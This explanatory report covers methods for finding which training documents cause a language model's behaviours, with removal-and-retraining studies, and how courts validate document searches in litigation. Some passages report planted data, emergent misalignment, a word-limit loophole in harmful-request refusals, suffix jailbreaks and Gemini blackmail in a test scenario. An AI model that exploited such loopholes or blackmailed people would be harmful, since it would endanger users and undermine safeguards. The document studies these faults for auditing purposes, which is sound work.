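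2. Remove the top of the ranking, such as the first 10%.
3. Retrain from the same starting model with the same settings, and measure the behaviour.
4. Go back to the full data, remove the same number of documents at random, retrain and measure again.
5. Add the suspected documents to a training set that does not produce the behaviour, and see whether it appears.

The random removal in step 4 matters because a model trained on less data may show less of everything it would have learned. Retraining also adds noise. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) compares two deletions of equal size, one of examples that a forecast had flagged as likely to cause misalignment and one of examples chosen at random. For one small Qwen model, the misalignment score was 0.021 with no deletion, 0.009 after the targeted deletion and 0.041 after the random one. For GPT-4.1, random deletion gave a lower score than targeted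 deletion. Both models showed little misalignment to begin with, so retraining only once for each type of deletion can easily mislead. In a study described below, researchers trained 12 models for each condition, combining four random initialisations with three orderings of the data.

Removing the documents (step 3) tests whether they are necessary for the behaviour, given the rest of the training data, while adding them back (step 5) tests whether they are sufficient, given the model being trained. If a search finds 250 of the 500 "Stay curious!" answers, removing them will probably change nothing, because the other 250 remain. Adding the same 250 to a clean training set would probably produce the behaviour.

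| | Adding them produces the behaviour | Adding them does not |
|---|---|---|
| Removing them weakens the behaviour | They are a main source of it | They contribute, but only in combination with other data |
| Removing them changes nothing | They can teach it, but something else teaches it too | The search probably found the wrong documents |

### A dataset with known causes

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee first tested their search methods on a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations, where they knew which examples caused the unwanted behaviour. Training on the financial advice produces emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad conduct also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The ordinary conversations don't have this effect.

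Each method selected 6,000 of the 12,000 documents to remove. Rosser and Lee then retrained the model, asked it eight questions 100 times each, and had GPT-4o judge the answers. The last column of the table gives the fall in misaligned answers as a share of the original rate.

| Method | Harmful documents removed | Recall | Misaligned answers | Misalignment removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | – | 18.7% | – |
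| Random | 3,019 | 50.3% | 13.9% | 26% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 70.8% | 12.2% | 35% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 67.6% | 6.1% | 67% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 76.4% | 2.7% | 86% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 97.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| True labels | 6,000 | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |

The activation method measures how fine-tuning shifted the model's activations on each document and looks for shifts similar to those seen on questions that bring out the behaviour. Every method removed as many documents as there were harmful ones, so precision equals recall for each method.

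Removing the documents flagged by the LLM judge worked as well as removing those identified by the true labels. Among the methods lower in the table, however, recall is a poor guide to the effect of removal. EK-FAC removed 191 more harmful documents than the activation method, but the retrained model gave twice as many misaligned answers. EK-FAC beat random removal by less than two percentage points, a gap that could easily be chance with 800 answers per model.

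#### Better detection without more effect

One explanation is that some harmful documents do much more harm than others. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples of harmful career advice, training 12 models per condition. Models trained on the full dataset gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time, and removing a random fifth of the data made almost no difference. Removing the fifth that influence functions ranked highest lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the lowest-ranked fifth raised it to almost 55%, even though every example removed was bad advice.

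Paulo and colleagues also trained on an equal mixture of good and bad advice. WildGuard, a safety classifier, separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998. AUC is the probability that a random bad example scores higher than a random good one. EK-FAC's AUC was only 0.9171, yet they report that it was better at choosing what to filter.

Two independent studies found that the method that is better at detection does not necessarily have a larger effect when documents are removed and the model is retrained, although the studies disagree about EK-FAC. Differences in their queries may explain part of this disagreement. Paulo and colleagues compared each training example with the difference between the model's aligned and misaligned answers, which cancels out whatever all its answers have in common.

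The researchers could not explain why some examples were influential. The influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but an LLM judge that scored examples on such qualities chose examples less effectively than EK-FAC did. The ranking also depended on the model. Scores from Qwen and Llama models generally worked less well for filtering Olmo's data than Olmo's own scores did.

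#### How little is enough

In the same study, training on a random 5% of the bad career advice (about 295 examples) produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. A search that found 95% of the bad advice could therefore miss enough to produce just as much misalignment.

Removal worked better on the labelled mixture, where the judge missed 163 harmful examples but the retrained model gave no misaligned answers. Those 163 were scattered among 5,837 ordinary conversations, while the 295 had no good examples to dilute them. How much of a behaviour survives therefore also depends on what else is in the data.

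### Ordinary fine-tuning data

Rosser and Lee next applied the same methods to behaviours that nobody had planted. Repeating Olmo 3's real SFT for every test would have cost too much, so they instead fine-tuned the mid-trained 7-billion-parameter model through a rank-64 adapter on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the SFT data.

They picked seven behaviours that the fine-tuned model showed more than the mid-trained one:

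- using bold type and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- mentioning ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- giving answers friendly to the Chinese government
- telling people that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

For each behaviour, the researchers wrote 100 questions and a scoring rubric, removed the 10% or 25% of documents that each search method ranked highest, and retrained the model. Only refusal fell clearly further than after random removal. At 10%, the other behaviours hardly changed. In one test, the researchers removed more and more documents in the order an LLM judge had ranked them for the habit of presenting both sides. The habit declined, but no faster than with random removal.

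The only apparent success came from a training run that had failed to turn the model into an assistant. Removing the documents selected with the probe sharply reduced mentions of ethical frameworks, but the resulting model also scored like the mid-trained model on every other behaviour. An auditor who measured only the target behaviour would have recorded a false positive.

#### Two surprising failures

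About 50 of the 25,000 documents (0.2%) contained "valid" along with a word like "feelings" or "concern". Removing 2,500 documents did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less. This is only weak evidence that those 50 had no effect, because the search methods may not have ranked them in the top 2,500. The LLM judge, for example, was instructed to ignore topical relevance and look for signs of deference and uncritical agreement. Deleting the 50 by keyword would be a more direct test.

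Rosser and Lee removed every bold marker from the training data and retrained the model. The share of answers with bold text did not fall. Because they removed every marker, this result doesn't depend on a ranking.

#### Where the habits came from

They then trained the mid-trained model on coding problems alone, and separately on science and reasoning problems alone. All the behaviours except refusal still appeared, though bold type and validating feelings were less prominent. To complete the causal test for refusal, they added the documents that the judge and probe had ranked in the top 25% to the coding-only set, and the model began to refuse again. Removing the documents had already weakened refusal, so it passed both tests.

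Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the other behaviours. Fine-tuning may teach them through faint traces spread over nearly all the data, in which case no small group of documents is responsible. Or the mid-trained model may already contain them as part of an assistant character that almost any fine-tuning on chat or problem-solving would bring out.

They lean towards the second explanation, and several checks support it. Olmo 3's mid-training data includes the Tülu 3 dataset, which is also a source of its SFT data. When they started the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay", a common opening for it, the model behaved more like the fine-tuned one and matched it on some behaviours, but refusal did not rise at all. Filtering also worked somewhat better when they started from a model that had not been through mid-training, especially for validating feelings.

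#### Limits of the reduced set-up

The reduced model was not a very good assistant. Rosser and Lee scored whether each answer was usable, and 49% of the reduced model's answers scored above zero, compared with 98% for the released model and 14.5% for the mid-trained one. Some of the measured differences between the models may reflect how often each one stayed on task.

With only a hundred answers per behaviour, the test could also miss a modest effect. If a model shows a habit in half its answers, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Training through an adapter can give different results from training every weight, as the experiments on subliminal learning showed. Full SFT, which uses about 100 times as much data, might teach some habits that the reduced version only brought out.

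Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, though, reports similar results for a much larger model, Gemini. It finds that filtering SFT data "frequently works surprisingly poorly". The post examines three traits that Gemini has after SFT but other models lack: negative emotion, confusion about dates, and blackmail in a contrived scenario.

Gemini's developers had good reason to filter at the SFT stage. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, given SFT and no later training, performed very similarly to the released models on a range of safety tests. Reinforcement learning was therefore not the main source of those safety properties, but the comparison doesn't show how much came from SFT and how much was already present after pretraining.

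### Where removal worked

#### Harmful requests with a word limit

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* traces an accidental fault in OLMo 2. After SFT, the model refused requests such as one for a message spreading false information about a competitor. After preference training, it still refused them unless they included a formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words". With that instruction, it complied with the competitor request 95% of the time.

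The researchers generated 8,000 harmful requests and found 150 that only the preference-trained model complied with, and only when the extra instruction was present. For each of the 150, they subtracted the model's average activations on the refusal from those on the harmful answer, then averaged the differences to get the probe. For each preference pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's average activations from the preferred answer's, and ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity of this difference to the probe. In the five highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with an offensive request and the rejected one refused.

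They then changed the training data in three ways and repeated the preference training from the SFT model each time:

| Change to the 378,000 preference pairs | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest | 63% |
| Keep those pairs but swap the preferred and rejected answers | 78% |
| Remove every pair with an answer from four of the 20 source models | 84% |

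Removing 30,000 pairs had no noticeable effect on mathematics or instruction following, but the model became slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. Swapping the answers lowered the mathematics score a little. The probe did better than an LLM judge and a gradient method at 30,000 pairs, but worse than both for the smallest removal.

The 63% result is the best evidence of origin, because swapping the answers also trains the model to refuse. The 84% result came from dropping four of the 20 models, which would remove about 37% of the pairs if all 20 had contributed equally, compared with 8% in the first row. Goodfire tried four ways of choosing the four models, each giving a different set, and 84% is the result for the most effective set. Dropping four models at random would show how much of the improvement came from how the models were chosen.

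Goodfire sells a platform for finding faults in training data, so it has a commercial interest in such results, but it also reports failures. For its *Predictive Data Debugging*, researchers planted references to goblins in a preference dataset until the model mentioned goblins in about half its responses, then located the planted data and removed the effect. The model had also learned two faults that nobody had planted, inventing web links and flattering people who asked nonsensical physics questions, and the same kinds of intervention only partly reduced them.

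#### Easier jailbreaks after harmless training

Ordinary SFT can make a model easier to trick into harmful answers, even when no training example looks harmful. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) searched Tülu 3's 939,343 SFT examples for the ones responsible. They compared each example's gradient with the gradients of 43,469 unsafe answers, removed the 20% of examples with the closest match, and trained three small models on the rest, three times each.

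The table gives the success rate of an attack on the models. The attack searches for a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model comply.

| Model | All data | After removal by LLM judge | After removal by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Gradient removal also beat random removal on all three models. Removing the examples picked by the judge, which scored each example for unsafe content, had almost no effect, because the examples that mattered did not look unsafe. They included failed attempts to run Python code, arithmetic told as a story and simple programming tasks. Reddy and colleagues suggest that very direct answers may teach a model the habit of complying immediately, but they stress that they have not tested this.

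The method partly succeeded on ordinary SFT data, although Rosser and Lee's labelled test would have given little reason to trust it. Removing nearly 188,000 examples prevented less than a quarter of the successful attacks on each of the three models.

The scores came from a 600-million-parameter Qwen model but still worked for Llama and Olmo. That seems to conflict with Paulo and colleagues' finding that influence scores work best on the model that produced them. Removing a large, varied fifth of the data may require less precision than picking out the worst of 5,900 similar examples.

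### Rewriting instead of deleting

A developer who has found influential documents can also change their content. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared the two approaches on abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank 64,000 SFT examples and selected 1,600 from each end of the ranking. According to the scores, one group should have strengthened abstention and the other should have weakened it.

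Deleting either group, or counting it twice, had weak and inconsistent effects on all four models tested, and worked no better than doing the same to random examples. Abstention sometimes moved in the opposite direction from what the scores predicted. Doubling the number of examples to 3,200 did not help.

They then kept the 1,600 prompts and replaced the answers with short statements saying that the model could not answer reliably. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined.

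| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Group predicted to strengthen abstention rewritten | Group predicted to weaken abstention rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Replacing the answers with statements of willingness to help reduced abstention. The influence scores were therefore useful, even though deleting the same examples achieved nothing.

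In the original test, OLMo 2 7B was right to decline 77% of the questions it declined. After the most effective rewriting, this fell to 68%.

Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they studied how the model refuses harmful requests. On one standard test, OLMo 2 7B scored 84% for safety, and deleting either group of training examples left it at about 83%. Rewriting the answers to sound compliant reduced the score to 42% or 58%, depending on the group, while doing the same to random examples reduced it to 63%. Rewriting the answers as refusals made the model safer on several tests, but in the worst case halved its score on harmless questions that sound dangerous.

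For an auditor, these results are better evidence of how to repair a behaviour than of where it came from. New training data can change a behaviour whatever caused it, as with Anthropic's stories about well-behaved AIs. Rewriting the data also doesn't always work. Stripping the bold markers from Olmo 3's data, one form of rewriting, failed. But that only removed a feature, whereas Luo and colleagues inserted 1,600 examples of the behaviour they wanted.

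### What separates the successes from the failures

The most useful clue to whether removing documents will eliminate a behaviour is whether the starting model already had it. Researchers removed every instance of Tülu 3's sign-off, "I hope it is correct", and of Olmo 3's bold type from the respective SFT data. After retraining, the sign-off disappeared but the bold type remained. The model that became Tülu 3 had apparently not picked up the sign-off in pretraining, while Olmo 3 had been through mid-training on data full of formatted answers.

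The other successes fit this pattern. OLMo 2 refused harmful requests with a word limit until preference training, and Olmo 3 did not learn to refuse from coding problems. An auditor can check this before searching by testing the model from the previous training stage, or by training on a part of the data that could not plausibly teach the behaviour. If the behaviour appears in either test, removing documents from the current stage probably won't get rid of it. In the Olmo 3 study, the coding-only run predicted the effect of removal better than any of the four search methods.

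Validating feelings is an exception. This behaviour was weaker after coding-only training, and another check also suggested that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had taught it, but removing documents and retraining the model still failed.

Most of the clear successes on ordinary data also concern whether a model refuses harmful requests. This may be because some of the data encourages refusal and some discourages it. Goodfire found pairs that rewarded compliance at the top of its ranking and pairs that rewarded refusal at the bottom, so removing either group could shift the balance. Removal could not work this way for a habit that nearly every document slightly encourages.

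The amount removed probably matters too. Luo and colleagues deleted 2.5% of their data in the refusal test and saw no benefit, while the successful removals took out 8% to 25%. But Rosser and Lee removed just as much for their other six behaviours and failed, so the amount can't be the whole explanation.

Planted data is much easier to deal with than the data behind a habit that arose on its own. It is usually uniform, makes up a large share of the collection and teaches something the model didn't do before. In the datasets that Kowal and colleagues filtered successfully with Concept Influence, for instance, half the examples were harmful. A developer could truthfully report that its search had 97% recall and removed all the misalignment in a planted test, even though the same search might do nothing about a habit that wasn't planted.

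### The judge's false positives on a real dataset

The labelled mixture also flatters the LLM judge's precision, because half the documents in it were harmful. The judge wrongly removed 163 of the 6,000 ordinary conversations, a false-positive rate of 2.7%. That is 27 times the 0.1% assumed in the earlier example of a judge reading a whole SFT dataset. If *r* is recall, *f* the false-positive rate and *p* the prevalence, then

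precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose a judge with a measured recall of 97.3% and a false-positive rate of 2.7% searched Tülu 3's SFT data for the 220 prompts that teach the model who made it.

| | Labelled mixture | SFT data |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 12,000 | 940,000 |
| Of the kind sought | 6,000 | 220 |
| Correctly flagged | 5,837 | 214 |
| Wrongly flagged | 163 | about 25,500 |
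| Precision | 97.3% | 0.8% |

The judge would flag about 25,700 documents, and about one in 120 of them would be an origin document. One person checking 20 documents an hour would need nearly 1,300 hours to check them all. For half the flagged documents to be origin documents at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 4,400.

A stricter cut-off would help. The 2.7% arose because the test required the judge to remove exactly 6,000 documents, and an auditor could keep only the highest-scoring documents on the list, with some loss of recall. A second judge with the same error rates would cut the list to about 900 documents, 208 of them correct, if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's. That is unlikely if both follow the same rubric.

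Low precision is less of a problem when the documents found are deleted than when someone has to read them. A developer could delete all 25,700 documents, less than 3% of the data, and the behaviour might well disappear. But that would not show that most of them had anything to do with it. To find the 214, the developer could sort the deleted documents by type, such as questions about the assistant's identity, and put back one type at a time, retraining the model each time.

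### What the methods cost

Scoring a post-training dataset is now fairly cheap. The table applies Goodfire's price of $2.50 an hour for an H100, a common AI chip, to Reddy and colleagues' method as well.

| Method | Data scored | Chip time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, once built | 378,000 preference pairs | 12 hours | $30 |
| Gradients (LESS) | 378,000 preference pairs | 128 hours | $320 |
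| LLM judge (GPT-5-mini) | 378,000 preference pairs | – | $500 |
| Gradients, last four blocks of a small model | 939,343 SFT examples | 8 hours | about $20 |

Reddy and colleagues reduced the computation by calculating gradients for only the model's last four blocks of layers and leaving out the Hessian. Their scoring model was also less than a tenth the size of Goodfire's, so the two gradient figures are not directly comparable. In the Olmo 3 study, EK-FAC took about two hours to score just 25,000 documents on eight H200s, a more powerful chip, and the LLM judge cost even more.

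Retraining takes more time and money than the search. Rosser and Lee found that it took up most of their time and budget, even with a reduced model. Testing seven behaviours with four methods at two cut-offs requires 56 training runs, not counting random removals or repeats.

Most auditors cannot afford to run this test on pretraining data. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so pretraining the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 5.93 trillion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. If an H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, one run takes about 173,000 GPU-hours and costs about $430,000. Comparing a targeted removal with a random one, with 12 runs of each, would cost more than $10 million.

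## How courts settle disputes over a search

Lawyers can't check a search by removing documents and rerunning events. A requesting party that doubts its opponent's search can complain to the opponent and, if they can't agree, ask a judge to decide. American judges have ruled on such disputes over technology-assisted review (TAR) since 2012. They have mostly decided how the producing party must test its search and what it must show the other side, and have generally not said which software or recall figure is good enough.

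### The legal standard

A lawyer has to sign every response to a discovery request. By signing, the lawyer certifies under Federal Rule 26(g) that they have made a reasonable inquiry and believe the response has no improper purpose and is not unreasonable. They do not certify that the production is complete. Magistrate Judge Peck (2012) wrote in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* that no lawyer could honestly certify that in a case with more than three million emails.

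The search must also be proportional to the needs of the case. Ahmadia and colleagues list the factors a judge weighs, including the money at stake, the importance of the issues, each side's resources and whether the likely benefit justifies the expense. The judge also weighs each side's access to the information, and this factor often favours the requesting party because its opponent holds the files.

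The producing party usually gets to choose its search method. The Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, holds in its sixth principle that producing parties are best placed to judge how to search their own files. Judges don't treat this principle as decisive. In *Pretrial Order No. 9* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to make the two sides adopt it in their search protocol. A party that chooses its own method must also be able to show that it has a sound way of testing the results.

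#### Why there is no required recall

A fixed minimum for recall would be hard to apply because measured recall depends on who reads the sample. Competent reviewers disagree so often that a careful review could fail an 80% requirement if another reviewer's decisions were the standard.

Recall counts every missed document equally, whether it is a copy of a routine email or the memo that decides the case. Nobody knows at the start of a search how much it will cost to find the next thousand documents, so a judge can't yet say whether the expense would be proportional.

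Figures of 70% to 80% do appear in many protocols, but usually as targets or as a trigger for further talks.

### Da Silva Moore and the first approval of TAR

In *Da Silva Moore*, five women accused the advertising group Publicis and its public relations subsidiary, MSL, of sex discrimination. Both sides accepted technology-assisted review (TAR) but disagreed about how to use it. MSL wanted to review and produce only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, at an estimated cost of $200,000. Judge Peck called this a "pig in a poke", since nobody yet knew how many important documents would rank below the cut-off.

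MSL planned to train the software partly on a random sample of 2,399 documents, refine it over seven rounds and then read another 2,399 from the discarded pile. It agreed to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged document it read, including those it had marked irrelevant. Peck approved the plan on 24 February 2012, citing this openness as one of his reasons. His opinion appears to be the first by a judge to accept TAR.

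The plaintiffs objected that no one had set how many relevant documents in the discard sample would count as a failure. Peck thought it was too early to say. One highly relevant document might require retraining the software, while several that added nothing might not matter. The district judge upheld his orders that April, as *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding* reports.

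Both sides had a point, since no one can know in advance how important a missed document will be, but a party that sets no standard beforehand can argue afterwards that almost any result is good enough. Even if a sample of 2,399 discarded documents had contained no relevant ones, by the rule of three the full pile of three million could still have held as many as about 3,750.

Later courts kept settling the details case by case. Ahmadia and colleagues cite *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), where the court set up a validation protocol to test both sides' productions, and the *Diisocyanates* antitrust litigation (2021), where the court weighed two competing validation proposals. They complain that federal courts have addressed validation too rarely, and in terms too specific to each case, to give litigants a general standard.

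### The Broiler Chicken protocol

The most influential protocol comes from an antitrust case about the chicken industry. The case had three proposed classes of plaintiffs and nearly 30 defendants, according to ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost in re Broiler Chicken*. In October 2017 the magistrate judge appointed Maura Grossman, who co-wrote much of the research on TAR, as special master. A special master is a neutral person who handles part of a case for the court, and Grossman's part was the disputes over electronic documents.

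The protocol that resulted, issued by Gilbert (2018), in *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information*, works as follows:

1. The producing party divides the documents into those its review marked responsive, those a person read and rejected, and those nobody read because TAR had excluded them.
2. It draws random samples of 500, 500 and 2,000 documents from these groups. If people read everything, there is no third group, and the samples are 500 and 2,500.
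3. It shuffles the 3,000 documents together and gives them to a lawyer who knows the case. The lawyer isn't told which group a document came from or how anyone marked it before.
4. It estimates recall from all the groups, using the formula for a stratified sample.
5. It gives the opponent and the special master the estimate, a table of the lawyer's decisions showing each document's group, and a copy of every responsive document in the sample that it had not already produced or marked for production, except privileged ones.
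6. The two sides discuss whether the review is substantially complete. If many important new documents remain, the review continues and the test may be repeated. If they can't agree, the special master decides, and either side can ask the court to review the decision.

A recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with a good review under this protocol, but a review doesn't pass or fail on recall alone. The opponent also gets to see what was missed. In ACEDS's hypothetical review of five million documents, which used the same sample sizes, the opponent would receive up to 240 missed documents. Reading them would be a much better way to judge whether they were trivial than relying on the recall estimate of 37%.

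The documents also give an opponent some protection against mistakes in the figures, since an opponent who receives only a percentage has little chance of noticing an error. In the *Domestic Airline Travel* antitrust litigation in 2018, the reported figures for a search proved wrong.

The protocol has two gaps. The lawyer who reads the sample works for the producing party and may have taken part in the original review. The opponent receives copies only of documents this lawyer calls responsive, so if the whole team defines "responsive" too narrowly, the opponent won't see the documents that would reveal the mistake.

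The other gap is that the test covers only documents that survived keyword filtering, on the assumption that this collection was adequate. Grossman and Cormack (2018), in *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, call it illogical to check the review while ignoring what earlier filtering removed. The protocol that Grossman signed as special master leaves that check to other parts of the process, such as negotiation over the search terms.

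### Letting the opponent read the sample

The 2024 order against Uber partly closes both gaps. Passengers who said that drivers had sexually assaulted them were suing the company, and the two sides had submitted rival protocols. Uber wanted to run its own validation test and then decide for itself whether to search further. The plaintiffs wanted their own reviewers to read every non-privileged document in the validation sample without knowing how Uber had marked it. Disagreements would go into a log, then to a meeting between the parties and finally to the court.

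Uber objected that the procedure gave the plaintiffs too much say over its search. On 15 March 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sided with the plaintiffs because the procedure would help ensure a reasonable production under Rule 26(g). The court also told the parties to discuss ways of measuring recall starting from the original collection, before any keywords or technology-assisted review (TAR) were applied.

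The court rejected the plaintiffs' request to help choose and mark a training sample because it considered this unnecessary for continuous TAR. It kept their proposal for talks about further searching if recall fell below 80%, but added that even recall below 70% would not necessarily make the review inadequate.

ACEDS says the court rejected a proposal by Uber to validate its search with an elusion sample alone, but the March order's section on TAR contains no such proposal. In its draft there, Uber offered to report how many responsive documents the sample contained from each of the three groups. ACEDS cites a later filing, from May 2024, but gives the docket number of a different case, about insulin prices. The March order is therefore better evidence that an opponent has a right to inspect a sample than that elusion samples are banned.

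### Insulin Pricing and the elusion sample

The court in the insulin case did reject validation by elusion sample, which leaves out documents that reviewers wrongly rejected. Express Scripts, a company that manages prescription drug benefits, planned to use continuous TAR and test it on an "elusion set" that excluded documents already put through quality control. The plaintiffs wanted samples from all documents subject to TAR.

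On 11 April 2025, Magistrate Judge Rukhsanah Singh ruled for the plaintiffs on how Express Scripts should test its search. In the passage that ACEDS quotes, she accepted that a responding party is best equipped to choose its search method and was reluctant to impose an opponent's test on it. But Express Scripts still had to show that its own test was reasonable, and on a limited record it had not. That test risked "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations", so she ordered Express Scripts to follow the *Broiler Chicken* procedure.

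eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) reports that Express Scripts did better on other points. The plaintiffs wanted a stopping rule fixed in advance, like the one in the Uber case, under which the review pauses for validation once consecutive batches of top-ranked documents are no more than 10% responsive. Singh preferred to let the stopping point emerge during the review. She accepted the company's promise to aim for recall of 70% or more, and thought it premature to make the company reveal which group each missed document came from.

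Her ruling doesn't settle the matter for other courts. Ahmadia and colleagues cite decisions from 2018 and 2023 that describe elusion tests as a way to validate a production. An auditor could fairly say that courts have begun to distrust elusion samples used alone, but not that American law forbids them.

### Disputes in 2026

#### A look at the rejected training documents

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was suing Uber and suspected that the company's reviewers were rejecting too many documents. Uber had produced about 18,000 documents and described its production as 25% complete. The FTC inferred a total of 72,000, which it called "shockingly low". Uber replied that the 25% figure left out Slack messages and that the total would probably be about 156,000.

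Uber's reviewers had marked about 10% of documents responsive. Uber said this was because the search terms were broad, while the FTC said the reviewers had defined responsiveness narrowly. On 2 July 2026 Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson observed that nobody could tell which explanation was right without data. He ordered Uber to hand over 300 random documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive in the first set used to train the classifier, according to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026).

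Uber argued that these documents were work product, meaning material that would reveal its lawyers' thinking. Hixson answered that, by that reasoning, responsive documents would be work product too, and no one would ever have to produce anything. Uber relied on *Winfield v. City of New York* (2017), but the judge in that case had also ordered a sample of 300 documents.

Such a sample can help estimate how many responsive documents the reviewers missed. Suppose they marked 10% of the training set responsive and the FTC finds that 30 of the 300 rejected documents should have been marked too. The reviewers would then have missed about 9 responsive documents for every 10 they marked, so their recall, the share of responsive documents they recognised, would be at most 53%. If the FTC finds none, the rule of three gives a recall of 92% or more, assuming the documents they marked were responsive.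 Neither result would measure what the search terms had missed.

The FTC also asked the judge to raise the recall target from 75% to 85%. He refused because the request came 11 days before Uber's deadline and was no longer practical.

#### A negotiated protocol

Other disputes end in agreement. In a Massachusetts antitrust suit against health insurers and a company called Zelis, the two sides filed rival protocols on 26 June 2026 that disagreed about validation, among other things. By 20 July they had submitted a joint protocol for the court's approval, attached to their *Joint Progress Report* (2026). The joint protocol closely follows the one in *Broiler Chicken* but uses smaller samples.

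| | Broiler Chicken, 2018 | Uber passengers, 2024 | Zelis, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample: marked responsive, rejected, never read | 500, 500, 2,000 | not given in the March order | 400, 400, 1,200 |
| Who reads it blind | the producing party's lawyer | the plaintiffs' reviewers, as a check on Uber | the producing party's lawyer |
| What the opponent sees | missed responsive documents, with their groups | every document in the sample that isn't privileged | missed responsive documents, without their groups |
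| Role of the recall estimate | 70% to 80% is consistent with a good review | below 80% leads to talks | 70% creates a presumption that the review is valid |

If measured recall is below 70%, the Zelis protocol requires more review and a new sample. This gives the producing party a second chance to pass by luck, a problem Lewis, Yang and Frieder identified with repeated testing. The protocol reduces this risk by letting the opposing party argue that a review is inadequate even if it passes.

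#### Generative AI

The disputes with Express Scripts and Uber concerned classifiers trained on people's decisions. The Zelis protocol also defines technology-assisted review (TAR) that way, so a language model that sorts documents by following a written prompt seems to fall outside the definition. Ahmadia and colleagues treat such a review as TAR with a new classification engine, and advise litigants to defend it through validation and documentation.

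The *Broiler Chicken* test would need little change for reviews done by a language model, since it samples the results and already applies to reviews done entirely by people. The FTC's remedy would be harder to apply because a language model may not need a training set from the case. An opponent would probably ask instead for the prompt and a sample of the documents the model rejected.

### Cost, delay and discovery about discovery

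Producing parties complain that these disputes become lawsuits within the lawsuit, with the parties investigating each other's searches instead of the facts. The Future Society and IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023) describes a party that adopts technology-assisted review (TAR) to save money, then has to defend positions nobody would have questioned in a manual review. The judge, who had hoped for a quicker case, has to referee "battles of experts over minutiae".

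*Broiler Chicken* shows how long a special master's involvement can last. *Certain Defendants' Motion for Leave to File Under Seal* records that the special master was still issuing rulings in October 2025, eight years after her appointment, and that two of the parties objected to them. The case is unusually large, though, and the filing does not show that the validation protocol caused the delay.

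The test is fairly cheap. MSL estimated a cost of $5 a document in *Da Silva Moore*. At that rate, reading 3,000 documents would cost $15,000, compared with $15 million for all three million emails. Parties can sometimes share the cost between cases. In Danas and Tishyevich's *Joint Stipulation* (2025), the plaintiffs in one lawsuit against the insurer Cigna agreed to let the company reuse the validation sample from another.

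Most of the expense probably comes from arguing about the rules, which is a reason to agree on them early. The model protocol supplies standard terms and calls for openness only where the other side needs it to trust the result. Courts can also adjust the burden without abandoning the search. In *Broiler Chicken*, the data company Agri Stats asked to be excused from searching its employees' files for much of the relevant period. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois refused, but told both sides to keep looking for ways to reduce the cost.

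Confidentiality is a better objection than cost to disclosing rejected documents, because a document irrelevant to the case may still contain something private or commercially sensitive. A random sample of 300 limits the exposure. The 2024 Uber order also allowed the plaintiffs to use rejected documents only to resolve disagreements about how Uber had marked them.

### Applying these methods to training data

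A developer that audits its own model has no opposing party with a right to demand any of this. It could adopt some of the methods voluntarily, or an outside auditor could insist on them before signing a report.

Agreeing on terms before the search would be the easiest court practice to apply to training data. The developer would write down the behaviour, the test prompts, the search methods and how much more the behaviour must decrease after removing targeted data than after removing random data. This would make it harder to run several methods and report only the most convenient one. Because a developer could quietly change terms it set for itself, it would have to publish them or give someone else a copy.

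The terms would also have to define what effort is proportional. A training data search has no amount in controversy, but the effort could be weighed against the possible harm instead. Spending millions of dollars on retraining might be justified to explain a tendency to blackmail people, but not to explain why a model writes "Stay curious!"

The three-group sample would work for common behaviours such as flattery, though only for finding documents that show them. It is unreliable when the documents are rare. Suppose a search finds 110 of the 220 prompts that teach Tülu 3 who made it, a recall of 50%, and the other 110 are among roughly 940,000 prompts that nobody read. A sample of 2,000 unread prompts has a 79% chance of containing none of them, which would put estimated recall at 100%. If the sample contained one, that prompt would represent 470 unread prompts, and estimated recall would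 be 19%. The estimate would almost never be close to the true 50%.

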